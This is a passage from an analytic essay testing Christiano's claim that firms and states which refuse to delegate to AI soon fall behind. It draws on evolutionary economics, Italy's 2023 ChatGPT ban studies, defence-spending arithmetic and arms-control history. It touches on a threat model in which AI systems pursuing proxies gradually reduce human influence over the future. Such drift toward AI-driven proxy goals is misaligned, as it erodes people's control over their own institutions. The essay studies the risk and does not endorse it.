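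Reversals like these are also a poor guide to how often delegation fails. A firm that is satisfied with its AI system has no reason to make an announcement, and neither does a firm whose customers haven't noticed that the service got worse. In financial advice or care for the elderly, where customers are least likely to notice a decline, delegation could do more harm than at Klarna and lead to fewer reversals.

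## How quickly markets punish firms that refuse

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank had time to notice their mistakes and reverse them. A firm that refuses to delegate may also have time, depending on how much worse than its rivals it can be, and for how long, and still survive. Even if AI lets firms serve their customers better or more cheaply, and the customers notice, the claim that refusing means losing still requires customers or investors to abandon firms that do without it. If that takes five years, a firm that refuses has to delegate or close before anyone knows how the delegating firms turned out, but if it takes fifty, the firm can wait to see how they do.

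### How losing firms are supposed to disappear

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict what kinds of firm will prevail without knowing what any manager is thinking, because firms that make a profit survive and firms that make losses disappear. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, only one of which had any gasoline stations. Anyone who knows where the stations are can predict which road will soon be the only one with traffic.

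His example about staffing is closer to delegation. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman says he doesn't adjust his workforce. Firms that already used few workers for each machine now have lower costs than the rest and are more likely to survive. After some years the typical firm uses fewer workers, though no manager has changed his mind. Delegation could spread in the same way. If AI lowers costs, firms whose managers like it will grow and those whose managers distrust it will shrink, so the economy will delegate more even if the distrustful managers never change their minds.

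For Alchian, however, a firm only needs a positive profit to survive, and it can earn one by doing better than its actual competitors. He compares this to a race, which someone wins even if all the runners loaf. A firm that keeps human judgment is therefore fairly safe while its rivals do the same or delegate badly, but it comes under pressure once enough of them delegate well.

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* (2017), the introduction to a journal issue, quotes his argument that a business prospers when it happens to behave as a well-informed profit maximizer would. A business that behaves otherwise tends to lose resources and can continue only if outsiders supply more. On this view, an industry ends up looking as if all its firms maximized profits.

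*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley 2007) describes two ways in which a firm could lose its resources. If it pays for its operations out of past profits, repeated losses eventually use them up. If it depends on outside money, investors stop supplying it. How long a firm can survive on past profits depends on the size of its losses. Suppose a firm that refuses to delegate to AI has reserves equal to half its yearly costs. If it loses 5 percent of its costs every year, the reserves last ten years. If the loss starts at 5 percent and grows by 5 percentage points a year because rivals' AI keeps improving, they last four years.

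For losses to drive refusers out of the market, several other conditions must also hold. Somebody has to start or expand a firm that delegates, and its owners have to reinvest the profits instead of spending them. Customers have to be willing to switch for a lower price, and the refuser can't have a license, subsidy or long contract that protects it. An online shop meets nearly all of these conditions, while a public hospital or a local water company meets few.

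### Rules that survive until prices change

The economist Sidney Winter, who wanted to take the comparison with evolution seriously, criticized Friedman's essay in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). According to Tokumaru's *Innovation and Organization*, Winter showed that if very strict conditions hold, only profit maximizers survive.

In Winter's model, firms follow settled rules for choosing their output and prices. Firms that make a profit reinvest it and grow, and firms that make a loss shrink. Change stops when every remaining firm just breaks even. Some of these firms don't follow a profit-maximizing rule, but their rules lead them to the same action as a profit maximizer at the prices they then face.

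Suppose one bank recalculates every month how many loan officers would be most profitable, while another always keeps one officer for every 500 loans. As long as the first bank's calculation also gives one officer for every 500 loans, the two banks earn the same and can coexist. If AI then makes most loan officers unnecessary, the first bank lets them go and the second starts to lose money. The second bank may have followed its rule successfully for eighty years, but nobody could have inferred from that record how it would do in the next ten.

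Winter also argued that losses can remove one kind of firm and leave another only if firms behave consistently. If a refusing firm gives up refusing in its second bad year, for example, losses can't weed it out. He took this point from the economist Edith Penrose, who had objected to Alchian in 1952. Penrose also pointed out that firms try to change the conditions they face. A firm that employs people might lobby for a law requiring human staff, while its rivals lobby for the opposite. Penrose concluded that economists know too little about these reactions to predict which firms will survive.

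### How far behind a firm can be

*What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) surveys research on why some firms produce more than others. The main measure is total factor productivity, which is how much a plant or firm produces from given amounts of labor, machinery and materials. In the average American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th percentile. The industries are narrowly defined, so the comparison is between plants that make similar products. Another study that Syverson cites found average ratios above five to one in China and India.

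If customers quickly abandoned worse producers, gaps this large would be hard to explain. Syverson sketches a model in which the gaps persist. A new firm pays to enter the industry and only then learns how productive it is. It also has fixed costs each year, so it closes if its productivity is below a certain cutoff. Firms above the cutoff stay in business even when their productivity differs widely. The best firm can't supply everyone, either because its costs rise as it expands or because customers want slightly different products and it would have to cut its price to attract those who prefer a rival's.

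In such a model, the refuser loses more when the more productive firm can expand more easily. Suppose two identical firms split a market equally, and one delegates and becomes 20 percent more productive. If output rises with the square root of the number of workers, each firm's most profitable size is proportional to the square of its productivity. The delegating firm becomes 1.44 times as large as the refuser, whose share falls from 50 to 41 percent. If output instead rises with the number of workers to the power of 0.8, expansion is easier, size is proportional to the fifth power of productivity, and the refuser's share falls to 29 percent.

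| Delegating firm's lead in productivity | Refuser's share if expanding is hard | Refuser's share if expanding is easy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 38% |
| 20% | 41% | 29% |
| 50% | 31% | 12% |
| 92% | 21% | 4% |

The last row uses the productivity gap that Syverson reports. In every row, the refuser's share falls once and then stays constant, as long as the firm can still cover its fixed costs. It keeps falling only if the productivity gap keeps widening. The earlier growth example, in which refusers' share shrinks every year, therefore holds only if AI keeps improving the delegating firm's performance or delegators invest their higher profits elsewhere.

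The refuser also has to survive a fall in prices. When expanding is hard, a firm that is 30 percent more productive than the cutoff can stay in business until its price falls by about 23 percent, if wages and fixed costs don't change. A 10 percent fall removes almost half its profit, so its owners might well close it or change its methods before the market forces them to.

AI could make expansion easier in many industries. A law firm that grows today has to find and train good lawyers. If it could copy AI systems instead, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, its market would move from the second column of the table toward the third, and a firm that refused to delegate would lose much more to a rival with a modest lead. This is a better reason to expect rapid losses than the historical figures, which come from industries where growing meant hiring people and building plants.

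### How long firms stay behind

Wide gaps persist within industries, but the same firms don't always stay at the bottom. Syverson cites studies in which producers ahead of their industry keep about 60 to 80 percent of their lead after a year. At those rates, half the lead disappears in roughly one and a half to three years. Leads probably last longer than that, because errors in the yearly data make them appear to fade faster. Still, much of the spread at any moment comes from firms having good and bad years.

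We therefore can't tell from the spread how long a firm that refuses to delegate on principle would last. At any given time, many firms are operating far below the best in their industry, and some of them will recover the next year while others will close. A firm that refuses on principle wouldn't recover in the ordinary way, because the cause of its disadvantage would remain.

Syverson considers it a robust finding, across countries, periods and industries, that more productive producers are more likely to survive. The selection argument is right to that extent, but selection can still be very slow. If 4 percent of productive firms and 6 percent of unproductive ones closed each year, more than half of the unproductive firms would still be open after ten years.

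Markets may also have become slower to punish firms in the United States. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2016) report in *Declining Business Dynamism* that firm formation, worker movement, and job creation and destruction had declined over the previous few decades. They consider it important to productivity growth that resources shift from less to more productive firms. If fewer new firms appear, an established firm that refuses to delegate probably faces fewer challengers. Their data end before the present generation of AI, which may make it cheaper to start a firm and so increase the number of challengers.

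Productivity is also hard to interpret because researchers usually see a firm's revenue and not the quantity it produces. If a private bank's clients pay extra to speak to a person, the bank takes in more money from the same inputs and looks more productive, even if its staff handle fewer clients. That is reasonable if the higher price reflects better service, but a bank that can charge more because its clients have nowhere else to go looks just as productive. Firms that refuse to delegate to AI and seem to do well may therefore be offering something people value, or may just have captive customers.

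### Firms that already decline useful methods

Many firms don't use methods that would probably make them more productive, and their experience is the closest available comparison to refusing AI. Syverson describes a study by Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen, whose team telephoned managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers asked open questions about 18 practices, such as how the firm monitors its operations, sets targets and promotes people, and scored the answers without telling the managers. When different interviewers scored the same firm, the correlation between their scores was 0.73.

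Firms with higher management scores had higher productivity, faster sales growth and a better chance of survival. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of management scores was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity. The productivity gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity was 32 percent, so management practices could account for between a tenth and a quarter of that gap. Many firms were still poorly managed, especially in Britain and France.

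The practices might have made firms better, or better firms might have adopted the practices, for instance because consultants recommend whatever they see successful firms doing. To separate the two, Bloom and Van Reenen used only the differences in management that they could predict from the intensity of competition in a firm's market and whether the founder's eldest son had inherited the job of chief executive. This made the estimated effect larger. The method works only if competition and inheritance affect productivity solely through management, which is doubtful for competition because it also drives out firms that are weak for other reasons.

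Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't raises the same problem. If firms with good managers and plenty of cash adopt AI first, they will outgrow the others even if AI does nothing for them, and a simple comparison will exaggerate how much firms lose by refusing. It can also understate the loss, if struggling firms adopt AI to cut costs and keep declining. The studies of programmers described earlier don't settle this, because none compared a firm that used AI with one that refused.

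Their results can still give a rough idea of the handicap. Suppose programmers account for a fifth of a software company's costs. If AI raises their output by 46 percent, the main estimate of He and colleagues, a rival that uses it saves about 6 percent of total costs, before paying for the AI. The rival saves about 2 percent with the smaller and less certain gain they found on older products. These savings are similar to the gains from good management. A software company that refused AI would then be about as badly placed as the many companies with mediocre managers.

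A call center that refuses to delegate would fare much worse. If wages are 70 percent of its costs and AI does half the work for very little money, a delegating rival's costs fall by about 35 percent. The rival then gets about 1.5 times as much from each dollar, as in the third row of the table, where the refuser keeps 31 percent of the market at best and 12 percent if its rival can expand easily. The call center would probably close or start delegating. The two outcomes differ mostly because the delegated work makes up a larger share of the call center's costs.

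The comparison with management will probably also become less reassuring over time. The methods Bloom and Van Reenen asked about don't improve much from year to year, so a firm that ignores them stays behind by a fairly stable amount. AI systems have been improving quickly, and a firm that could survive without this year's version may not be able to survive without the version available in five years.

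### Investors may act before customers do

Investors can act on a firm's expected profits before it has sold anything. Blume and Easley consider markets in which every investor has correct expectations and people can trade claims on every possible future event. In such markets, nobody would fund a firm that failed to maximize profits, so it would never start producing. If delegation is more profitable, a new firm that refused to delegate would not get funded.

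Real investors are often wrong, which can hurt or help a firm that refuses to delegate to AI. If they overrate AI, a firm that keeps people for good commercial reasons may be unable to raise money. If they underrate it, or share the founder's scruples, they may keep a refusing firm alive for years. Blume and Easley point out that the firm's fate then depends on whether its investors avoid losing their own money.

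Investors with bad judgment don't necessarily lose their money. In the ideal markets described above, if all investors are equally patient, those with accurate beliefs end up with all the wealth, but this can fail in less complete markets. Blume and Easley give the example of investors who are too optimistic about an asset and push its price so high that sensible investors decide to spend more now and save less. That choice is reasonable, but it shrinks the sensible investors' share of wealth. Enthusiasm for AI could do the same to skeptics, who may be right that shares in AI companies are too expensive and still end up with little influence over which firms receive capital.

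An owner can also keep his wealth from depending on his firm. Someone who runs a small publishing house with human editors can invest his savings in companies that delegate, so his share of the world's wealth may hold up even if his publishing house loses readers. In Christiano's terms, he has protected part of what matters. But he has done so by funding other people's delegation, and his money advances the proxies their AI systems pursue as much as any other investor's does.

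### When the better firm loses

Selection doesn't always favor the more efficient firm, even among firms that behave consistently. Blume and Easley showed in earlier work that the profitability of one kind of firm can depend on how much capital the other kinds have. Prices change as some firms grow and others shrink, so their ranking by profitability can change. The process may never reach a stable state, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

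Scarcity could protect firms that refuse to delegate to AI. Suppose most accountants delegate their work to AI, but a tenth of clients still insist on a person. While human accountants are common, they compete for those clients and earn little extra. Once they are rare, they can charge more, and refusing becomes profitable again. The number of refusers would then stop falling when it matched the remaining demand, so the trade would shrink but not disappear.

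Profits also vary from year to year, which affects which firms survive. In work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that Blume and Easley describe, an owner who wants the most valuable stream of dividends takes money out of the firm once its reserves reach a certain level, so a long enough run of bad luck will bankrupt it. The rules that give a firm the best chance of surviving leave more money in it. A company that refuses to delegate, earns less and hoards its earnings could therefore outlive a more profitable rival that pays everything out.

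Size may also protect firms. *Evolutionary Logics* summarizes a theory by the organizational researcher William Barnett that large firms are less likely to fail even when they compete poorly. Small firms lack this protection, so those that survive should be unusually strong competitors, and Barnett's data matched that prediction. If he is right, a national insurer that refuses to delegate could continue for decades, while a two-person brokerage with the same policy might not last three years. But the insurer's survival wouldn't show that refusing did it little harm, since it could be losing customers all that time.

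The same survey describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison, who adjusted their models to match evidence from many industries. In the simulations, competition among organizations took a very long time to settle, and a weaker strategy that gained an early foothold was often never displaced. Firms that rely on human judgment have a foothold now because they hold most of the customers, contracts and licenses. A rival has to be enough better that people will bother to switch.

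Luck makes all of this hard to see. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs are still playing after ten years, purely by chance. A refusing firm that has prospered for ten years may also owe its success to luck, and so may a delegating one. A paper in the issue that *Evolutionary Logics* introduces finds that when luck persists from year to year and is occasionally extreme, the best results come to reflect luck more than skill.

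### Firms that copy instead of closing

Counting how many refusing firms close would miss much of the pressure on them, because most firms that fall behind can change their methods. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, mainly because they can't work out the best course for themselves and because copying protects managers from blame. He thought a manager's failure would be excused as bad luck if the manager had followed the usual practice, but not if the manager had tried something new.

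Delegation could spread in this way long before refusing became unprofitable. Suppose three admired retailers hand their purchasing to AI and have a good year. Other retailers can't tell whether the AI caused it, but their directors will ask why they haven't done the same, and a manager who refuses will have to explain himself if next year's results are poor. He may give in to avoid blame, even if his firm hasn't lost a customer. Clarke's police chief is in much the same position. This kind of pressure weakens the refusal claim as an explanation, because firms might delegate even if holding out wouldn't have hurt them.

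Copying makes refusal safer in one respect, because a firm that waits can still change its mind. Christiano's argument requires that option to disappear at some point, and for firms it may disappear gradually. *Evolutionary Logics* reports a study by Elizabeth Pontikes and Barnett, who found that organizations need a steady commitment to a field of knowledge before they can use it well in the market. Those that moved into a field once everyone knew it was valuable benefited less from it. A bank that ignored AI for ten years and then bought the same system as its rivals might have no one who knew which decisions to entrust to it. It could reduce that risk by having a small department work with AI all along while people stayed in charge of lending.

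## Whether states that put on the brakes fall behind

In the only sentence about refusal in *What failure looks like*, Christiano claims that states that put on the brakes soon fall behind the others in wealth and military strength. This claim matters more than anything he implies about firms. A firm that falls behind can copy its rivals, and its owners can move their savings into companies that are doing better, but the citizens of a state have fewer such options.

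Braking is as dangerous as Christiano suggests only if three claims hold: restraint in using AI slows a country's growth, slower growth weakens it militarily, and military weakness costs it control of its own future. Christiano doesn't state the third claim, but he needs it for his conclusion that human values end up with little influence. Any of the three could fail while the others hold. A country might keep AI out of its courts and police and still grow as fast as its neighbors. It might grow more slowly but keep defenses strong enough to deter attack, or have an army as small as Ireland's and still govern itself.

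### Why states might have to copy one another

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations in the late twentieth century, gave the best-known reason to expect states that put on the brakes to fall behind. No government stands above states to protect them, so each has to look after itself. States copy the methods that make others strong, and those that don't become easier to coerce or attack. The argument resembles Alchian's account of firms, with security in place of profit, and it applies even if no leader wants to dominate other states.

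*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that states compete because they need security, and warns that AI could change what their power depends on. AI that automates labor could become the source of economic competitiveness, and a state with superior military AI could dominate its rivals.

Selection probably works less reliably on states than on firms. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers, enough for luck to average out. There are only about two hundred states, and few are great powers, so one badly judged war or one talented general can outweigh a century of sound policy. States also rarely disappear, so successful practices would have to spread mainly by copying.

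Where states did drive out their competitors, they took a long time to do it. *Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) explains why sovereign territorial states had an advantage over other forms of political organization. Their rulers standardized things like weights and measures across their territory, which made their economies more orderly, and this went together with a greater capacity to wage war. One of their rivals, the Hanseatic League, was an association of trading towns in northern Europe that had existed for centuries when it held its last general assembly in 1669. A merchant in Lübeck could have spent his whole career in the League while it was losing to territorial states without noticing much difference.

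There is better evidence that states copy one another under pressure. According to *Technological Change and the International System*, over two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated in a few states. The proposed reason is that this makes the system more competitive, so leaders who fear attack or coercion become more willing to pass policies that speed adoption. Government policies to promote technology were also related to concerns about rising international competition.

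This supports Waltz on how states behave, but it provides little evidence about what happens to a state that holds out. Leaders may adopt a technology because they fear a neighbor who never meant to attack. If nearly all adopt it for that reason, there are few holdouts to study. The finding also implies that a government surrounded by many rivals of similar strength should find it harder to put on the brakes than one in a quieter period.

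### What happened when Italy switched off ChatGPT

The closest thing to an experiment on the first claim, that restraint slows growth, took place in Italy in 2023. On 31 March the Italian data protection authority decided that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The decision surprised almost everyone and had nothing to do with the economy, so researchers can study the ban's effects without worrying that Italy imposed it because its firms were already struggling.

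The first estimate came from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. It reported that Italian output fell by around 50 percent in the first two business days and then recovered.

A year later they replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which came to a very different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the ban with the same days of the week after it, and subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy. Their main measure was whether a user did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, such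 as submitting code or reviewing someone else's, which about 23 percent of users did on an average day.

The ban had no significant effect on this figure. Italians became an estimated 0.6 percentage points more likely to do some work, with a plausible range, based on the standard error, from about 0.9 points less likely to 2.1 points more likely. A fall of more than about 4 percent of the usual level therefore looks unlikely, and a fall of half is out of the question. Counting active days could miss a drop in how much people did each day, but the findings were broadly the same when Kreitmeir and Raschky used amounts instead.

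Users whose GitHub accounts dated from 2017 or later, whom the study treats as less experienced, did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing some work on a given day rose by about 1.9 points, or 8 percent of its usual level, and project owners accepted a larger proportion of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). Their rate of closing issues fell by 0.8 points from a usual level of 2, though the statistical evidence for this fall is weak.

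Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners gained from losing ChatGPT because the 2023 version often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners were slow to detect the errors. They cite an experiment in which 52 percent of its answers to programming questions contained errors and readers overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

The study tests a much milder measure than putting on the brakes, and it covers only four working days. Italians could still use GitHub Copilot, an autocomplete tool for code, and could get around the block with a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location. Searches for such services jumped in the days after the ban. A government that kept out today's AI agents would give up far more than Italy did. The study does show that a country can lose nothing by declining a tool that isn't good yet, and that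 an early estimate of the damage can be very wrong.

### What investors thought the ban would cost

The evidence from share prices is gloomier. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, sorted Italian companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist, then compared the exposed firms with European firms of similar size and profitability in the same industries. The exposed Italian firms' shares did about 9 percent worse over the four weeks of the ban.

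To check whether these firms suffer more from any bad news about Italy, the researchers looked at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's gave Italy's government debt a negative outlook, and found no similar pattern. They also tried two other measures of exposure, how often managers mentioned AI in calls with investors and how often shareholders searched for AI-related information. The estimated losses were 8.7 and 6.8 percent, respectively.

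A month without ChatGPT can't have directly done enough damage to explain the 9 percent fall. If a firm's profits stay level and investors discount the future at 8 percent a year, its shares are worth twelve and a half years of profit, and losing an entire month's profit would lower their value by about 0.7 percent. If the ban caused the fall, investors must have expected something longer, probably further restrictions on AI in Italy. Prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after the service returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors remained unsure whether the reopening would last.

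So the fall measures investors' fears, which may or may not have been right. Even so, a software company whose shares have dropped 9 percent raises less money when it sells new ones, and may hire fewer people as a result. A government's restrictions can therefore hurt its economy before they have affected anyone's work.

The Italian stock market as a whole did not change significantly, though Bertomeu and colleagues say they can't measure accurately how it would have moved without the ban. They suggest that a ban may protect large firms, which dominate the stock market, from challengers. Newer and smaller firms lost more than older and larger ones, perhaps because ChatGPT had given small firms cheap access to abilities that only large firms used to have. A country that restricts AI could therefore look healthy for years because its established companies are doing well, while the companies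 that would have replaced them never start.

The ban's effect on financial analysts is easier to interpret, because analysts inside and outside Italy cover the same companies. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts did for the same firm, and that the ban made forecasts less accurate. The effects were larger among analysts whose earlier reports appeared to have used AI. The ban did reduce how much these analysts got done. That doesn't establish how much a country's growth depends on such work, and four weeks is far too short for the loss to show in national income.

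### How fast a growth gap opens

Earlier technologies may be a better guide than Italy's ban to how far years of restraint would set a country back. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how technology shifts power between great nations. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, quotes his view that a change of economic leadership between the United States and China would depend more on their relative success in "diffusing AI throughout their economies over many decades" than on which country invented the most advanced systems first.

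Ding's view partly supports Christiano. It suggests that a country could stop training the largest models at modest cost if it kept using existing ones. But limiting use, which is Christiano's subject, would be expensive. Ding's view also implies that the loss would be slow, which counts against Christiano. If AI raises one country's annual growth from 2 to 3 percent and a braking country of the same size stays at 2, the first is about 10 percent larger after a decade and about 63 percent larger after fifty years. The braking country falls behind, though hardly "rapidly", and it has time to see how delegation affects the other country.

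Christiano assumed much faster growth than that. In his scenario, AI systems would do much of the work that made earlier technologies slow to spread, such as redesigning factories and training staff. Nobody has yet observed an economy growing this way, so the strongest case that states that put on the brakes would fall behind "rapidly" still rests on a forecast.

### From a smaller economy to a weaker army

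A poorer state can keep up militarily for a while by spending a larger share of its income on its forces. Suppose two countries have equal economies and each spends 3 percent of output on defense, and then one of them puts on the brakes. The table shows the share of output it would have to spend to match its rival's budget.

| Growth of rival and braking country | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
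|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 1% | 3.3% | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| 8% and 3% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 7.7% |
| 30% and 3% | 9.6% | 31% | more than it produces |

In the first row, the braking country barely has to change its budget. In the second, keeping up would strain its budget after twenty years, but countries have sustained such spending before. The Soviet Union matched a much richer United States for decades by spending a far larger share of its output on its forces, which left much less for everything else. In the third row, the braking country has perhaps five years before it must give up matching its rival. The second claim, like the first, depends mostly on how much AI speeds up growth.

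However, a country that puts on the brakes could fall behind even if it matched its rival's military spending. Money spent on drones that AI designs and flies could go much further than the same money spent on tanks and crews.

A state that puts on the brakes could try to avoid falling behind by delegating only in its weapons laboratories. Ngo thought something like this possible, because he expected military advantage to come from a few pivotal technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021) give a reason for doubt in *Engines of Power*. They compare AI with electricity, which found uses everywhere and kept improving, and they criticize theories of military innovation for focusing on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. They argue that the military effects of a technology like electricity are broad and come late, and that they favor armies that can draw on a strong civilian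 industry. An army needs electricians, for example, and gets most of them from a society that already uses electricity. On this view, a country whose hospitals, factories and schools did without AI would have trouble staffing an army that relied on it.

If AI resembles electricity, though, a country that brakes has time to respond, because the effects come late. If AI resembles the atomic bomb instead, the danger comes quickly, but a narrow exception for weapons research might be enough. Christiano's claim is strongest if AI is as broad in its effects as electricity and as fast as the bomb.

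Some countries also don't need to match their rivals. North Korea has a tiny fraction of South Korea's output and faces an American-backed army across its border, yet nobody has seriously tried to remove its government by force since it acquired nuclear weapons. A state that could destroy several of an attacker's cities can survive being behind in nearly everything else. This protection would fail if AI allowed an attacker to find and disable the weapons first, for example by tracking submarines that are now hard to detect. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns more generally that AI could let one state dominate others.

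### From weakness to losing control

Few internationally recognized states have vanished through conquest since 1945, although many have had armies that a neighbor could have beaten easily. The exceptions include South Vietnam, which North Vietnam absorbed in 1975, and Kuwait, which Iraq annexed in 1990 before an American-led coalition drove it out within seven months. If losing means another state conquering and absorbing yours, slowing the adoption of AI hardly looks dangerous.

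This record depends on how strong states have chosen to behave. They have usually preferred trade to annexation, and some of them have punished conquest. But a stronger neighbor may decide differently, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. A country that plans to be weak for a century is betting that stronger states will keep respecting borders, even if some of them have handed their foreign policy to AI by then.

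A state can also lose control without being conquered. In the early nineteenth century China had one of the largest economies in the world, perhaps the largest, but Britain defeated it in the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842 with better ships and guns. China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to foreign merchants and accept limits on its tariffs. Later wars brought further concessions. For most of the following century China kept its government and, with some losses, its territory, but foreigners decided much of its trade policy.

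Japan faced similar demands when an American fleet arrived in 1853. It had kept most foreigners out for two centuries, and it too signed unequal treaties. From 1868 a new government adopted foreign railways, factories, military methods and much else. Japan defeated China in a war in 1895 and recovered full control over its tariffs in 1911. So a country that had held back for two centuries caught up in a few decades, after losses it could bear.

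Both cases support Christiano's claim that a state that falls behind in technology can lose control over its affairs. Japan's recovery suggests that the loss need not be permanent, but its government could buy steamships and other machines, hire foreign engineers and send students abroad. A country that wants to catch up on AI in 2050 will depend on whether the leaders are willing to sell, and on how quickly their systems improve while it learns. If the leaders are growing at 30 percent a year, a forty-year delay would end its chances of catching up.

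A state that puts on the brakes could also suffer the milder kind of loss, a shrinking share of influence. It could end up like Ireland, which is prosperous and governs itself but has little effect on what the world will look like in two hundred years. This may be acceptable to people who care mainly about their own country. Christiano cares about how much human values count in the long-run future, so for him it would still be a failure if contented states like this were surrounded by much larger powers driven by proxies.

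### Fear of falling behind and evidence of it

Governments act on the fear of falling behind before there is evidence for it. Four days after OpenAI blocked Italian users, Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, said he hoped the tool would soon be available again, because otherwise "Italy will have a gap compared to all other European countries." Italian developers complained online that the ban threatened their competitiveness. Nobody had measured a gap by then, and the later study of programmers found none that week.

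In the years after ChatGPT appeared, most governments outside the European Union also hesitated to pass new laws on AI, partly because they feared losing a competitive advantage or sending innovation abroad. Their hesitation is evidence of how leaders think, but only weak evidence that a law would have had those effects.

Fears of falling behind have been badly wrong before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By the following autumn, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of launchers and that the United States was well ahead. The American buildup continued anyway, and the Soviet Union responded with a larger one.

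Fear of falling behind can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a dozen governments would like to keep human judgment in their armies, but each automates because it wrongly believes the others are doing so. A thirteenth government that holds out then does face twelve automated armies, and its critics can cite them as proof that refusing was always hopeless. In the payoff table for two rival states, this corresponds to both automating because each misjudged the other, even if the true payoffs would have let them avoid that bad outcome.

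A state could also make the opposite mistake and see no danger in braking. If AI's effects on military strength arrive late, as Ding and Dafoe argue, a braking state would see nothing wrong for years, much as China's rulers saw little reason for alarm in 1820. Clear evidence from a war would come too late to be of much use to the loser. A government therefore needs earlier signs, such as whether its officers lose exercises against forces that use AI.

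### States that declined a technology alone

States have sometimes given up a powerful technology without agreement from their rivals and come to no harm. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons program in 1969. Three years later it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but provides no inspections. The Soviet Union also signed, but secretly ran an enormous program until the early 1990s. The United States suffered no visible disadvantage in those twenty or so years. It already had nuclear weapons, and germs are hard to aim and may infect the side that uses them.

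In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, although supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Britain and France carried on with Concorde, which entered service with only two airlines and never repaid its development cost. Sweden looked into building nuclear weapons after the Second World War and gave up in the 1960s. It remained independent, though it could probably have counted on American help in a war.

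Ukraine is the obvious counterexample. It gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Moscow had kept operational control of the warheads, so it isn't clear that Ukraine could have used them to deter anyone. But few governments will conclude from Ukraine's experience that giving up a source of strength is safe.

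None of the technologies that states safely declined would have made their economies grow faster. A supersonic airliner doesn't help its owner build the next airliner, whereas AI that does research might help its owner build better AI. The United States lost little by renouncing biological weapons in 1969 because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. If AI raises the growth rate of a whole economy, a state that declines it gives up a little more every year, and none of these precedents involved a loss that grew in that way.

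### Braking together

States that restrain themselves together avoid most of this loss, but each has to know whether the others are keeping their word. In the repeated version of the payoff table, where the rival responds after one year, a state doesn't benefit from cheating if it values each year at least 40 percent as much as the year before. That threshold rises to 83 percent if the rival takes five years to detect the cheating and 91 percent if it takes ten, so long delays can tempt even fairly patient governments to cheat.

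This is why many arms agreements include detailed rules for inspection. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles, and each stationed a team outside one of the other's missile factories. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The Biological Weapons Convention had many more members but no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons program while belonging to it.

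Even a well-kept agreement can push competition elsewhere. The five leading naval powers limited their battleships and aircraft carriers in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, then competed in building cruisers, which the treaty restricted only in size. Japan, which had accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States, came to resent the terms and gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave.

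Inspectors could probably check some limits on AI. Training the largest models takes data centers that draw as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them as easily as they can photograph missile silos. A trained model is much harder to track, because it is a file that someone can copy. A promise to limit delegation, such as having human officers approve every strike or human officials decide every asylum case, would be even harder to verify. A government could have an officer approve whatever the system recommends, and an inspector watching him might not be able to tell whether he was using his own judgment.

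States would therefore find it easiest to agree on limits to the size of the systems they train, but size bears only indirectly on the problem in Part I. A police force can suppress complaints with a fairly small model. This doesn't threaten neighboring countries, so they have little reason to demand a limit on it, and the government has little competitive reason to resist one. Much of the delegation Christiano describes is domestic in this way, and a country could restrain it alone without weakening its army, unless the restraint also slowed its economy.

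## Whether individuals who keep their own judgment lose out

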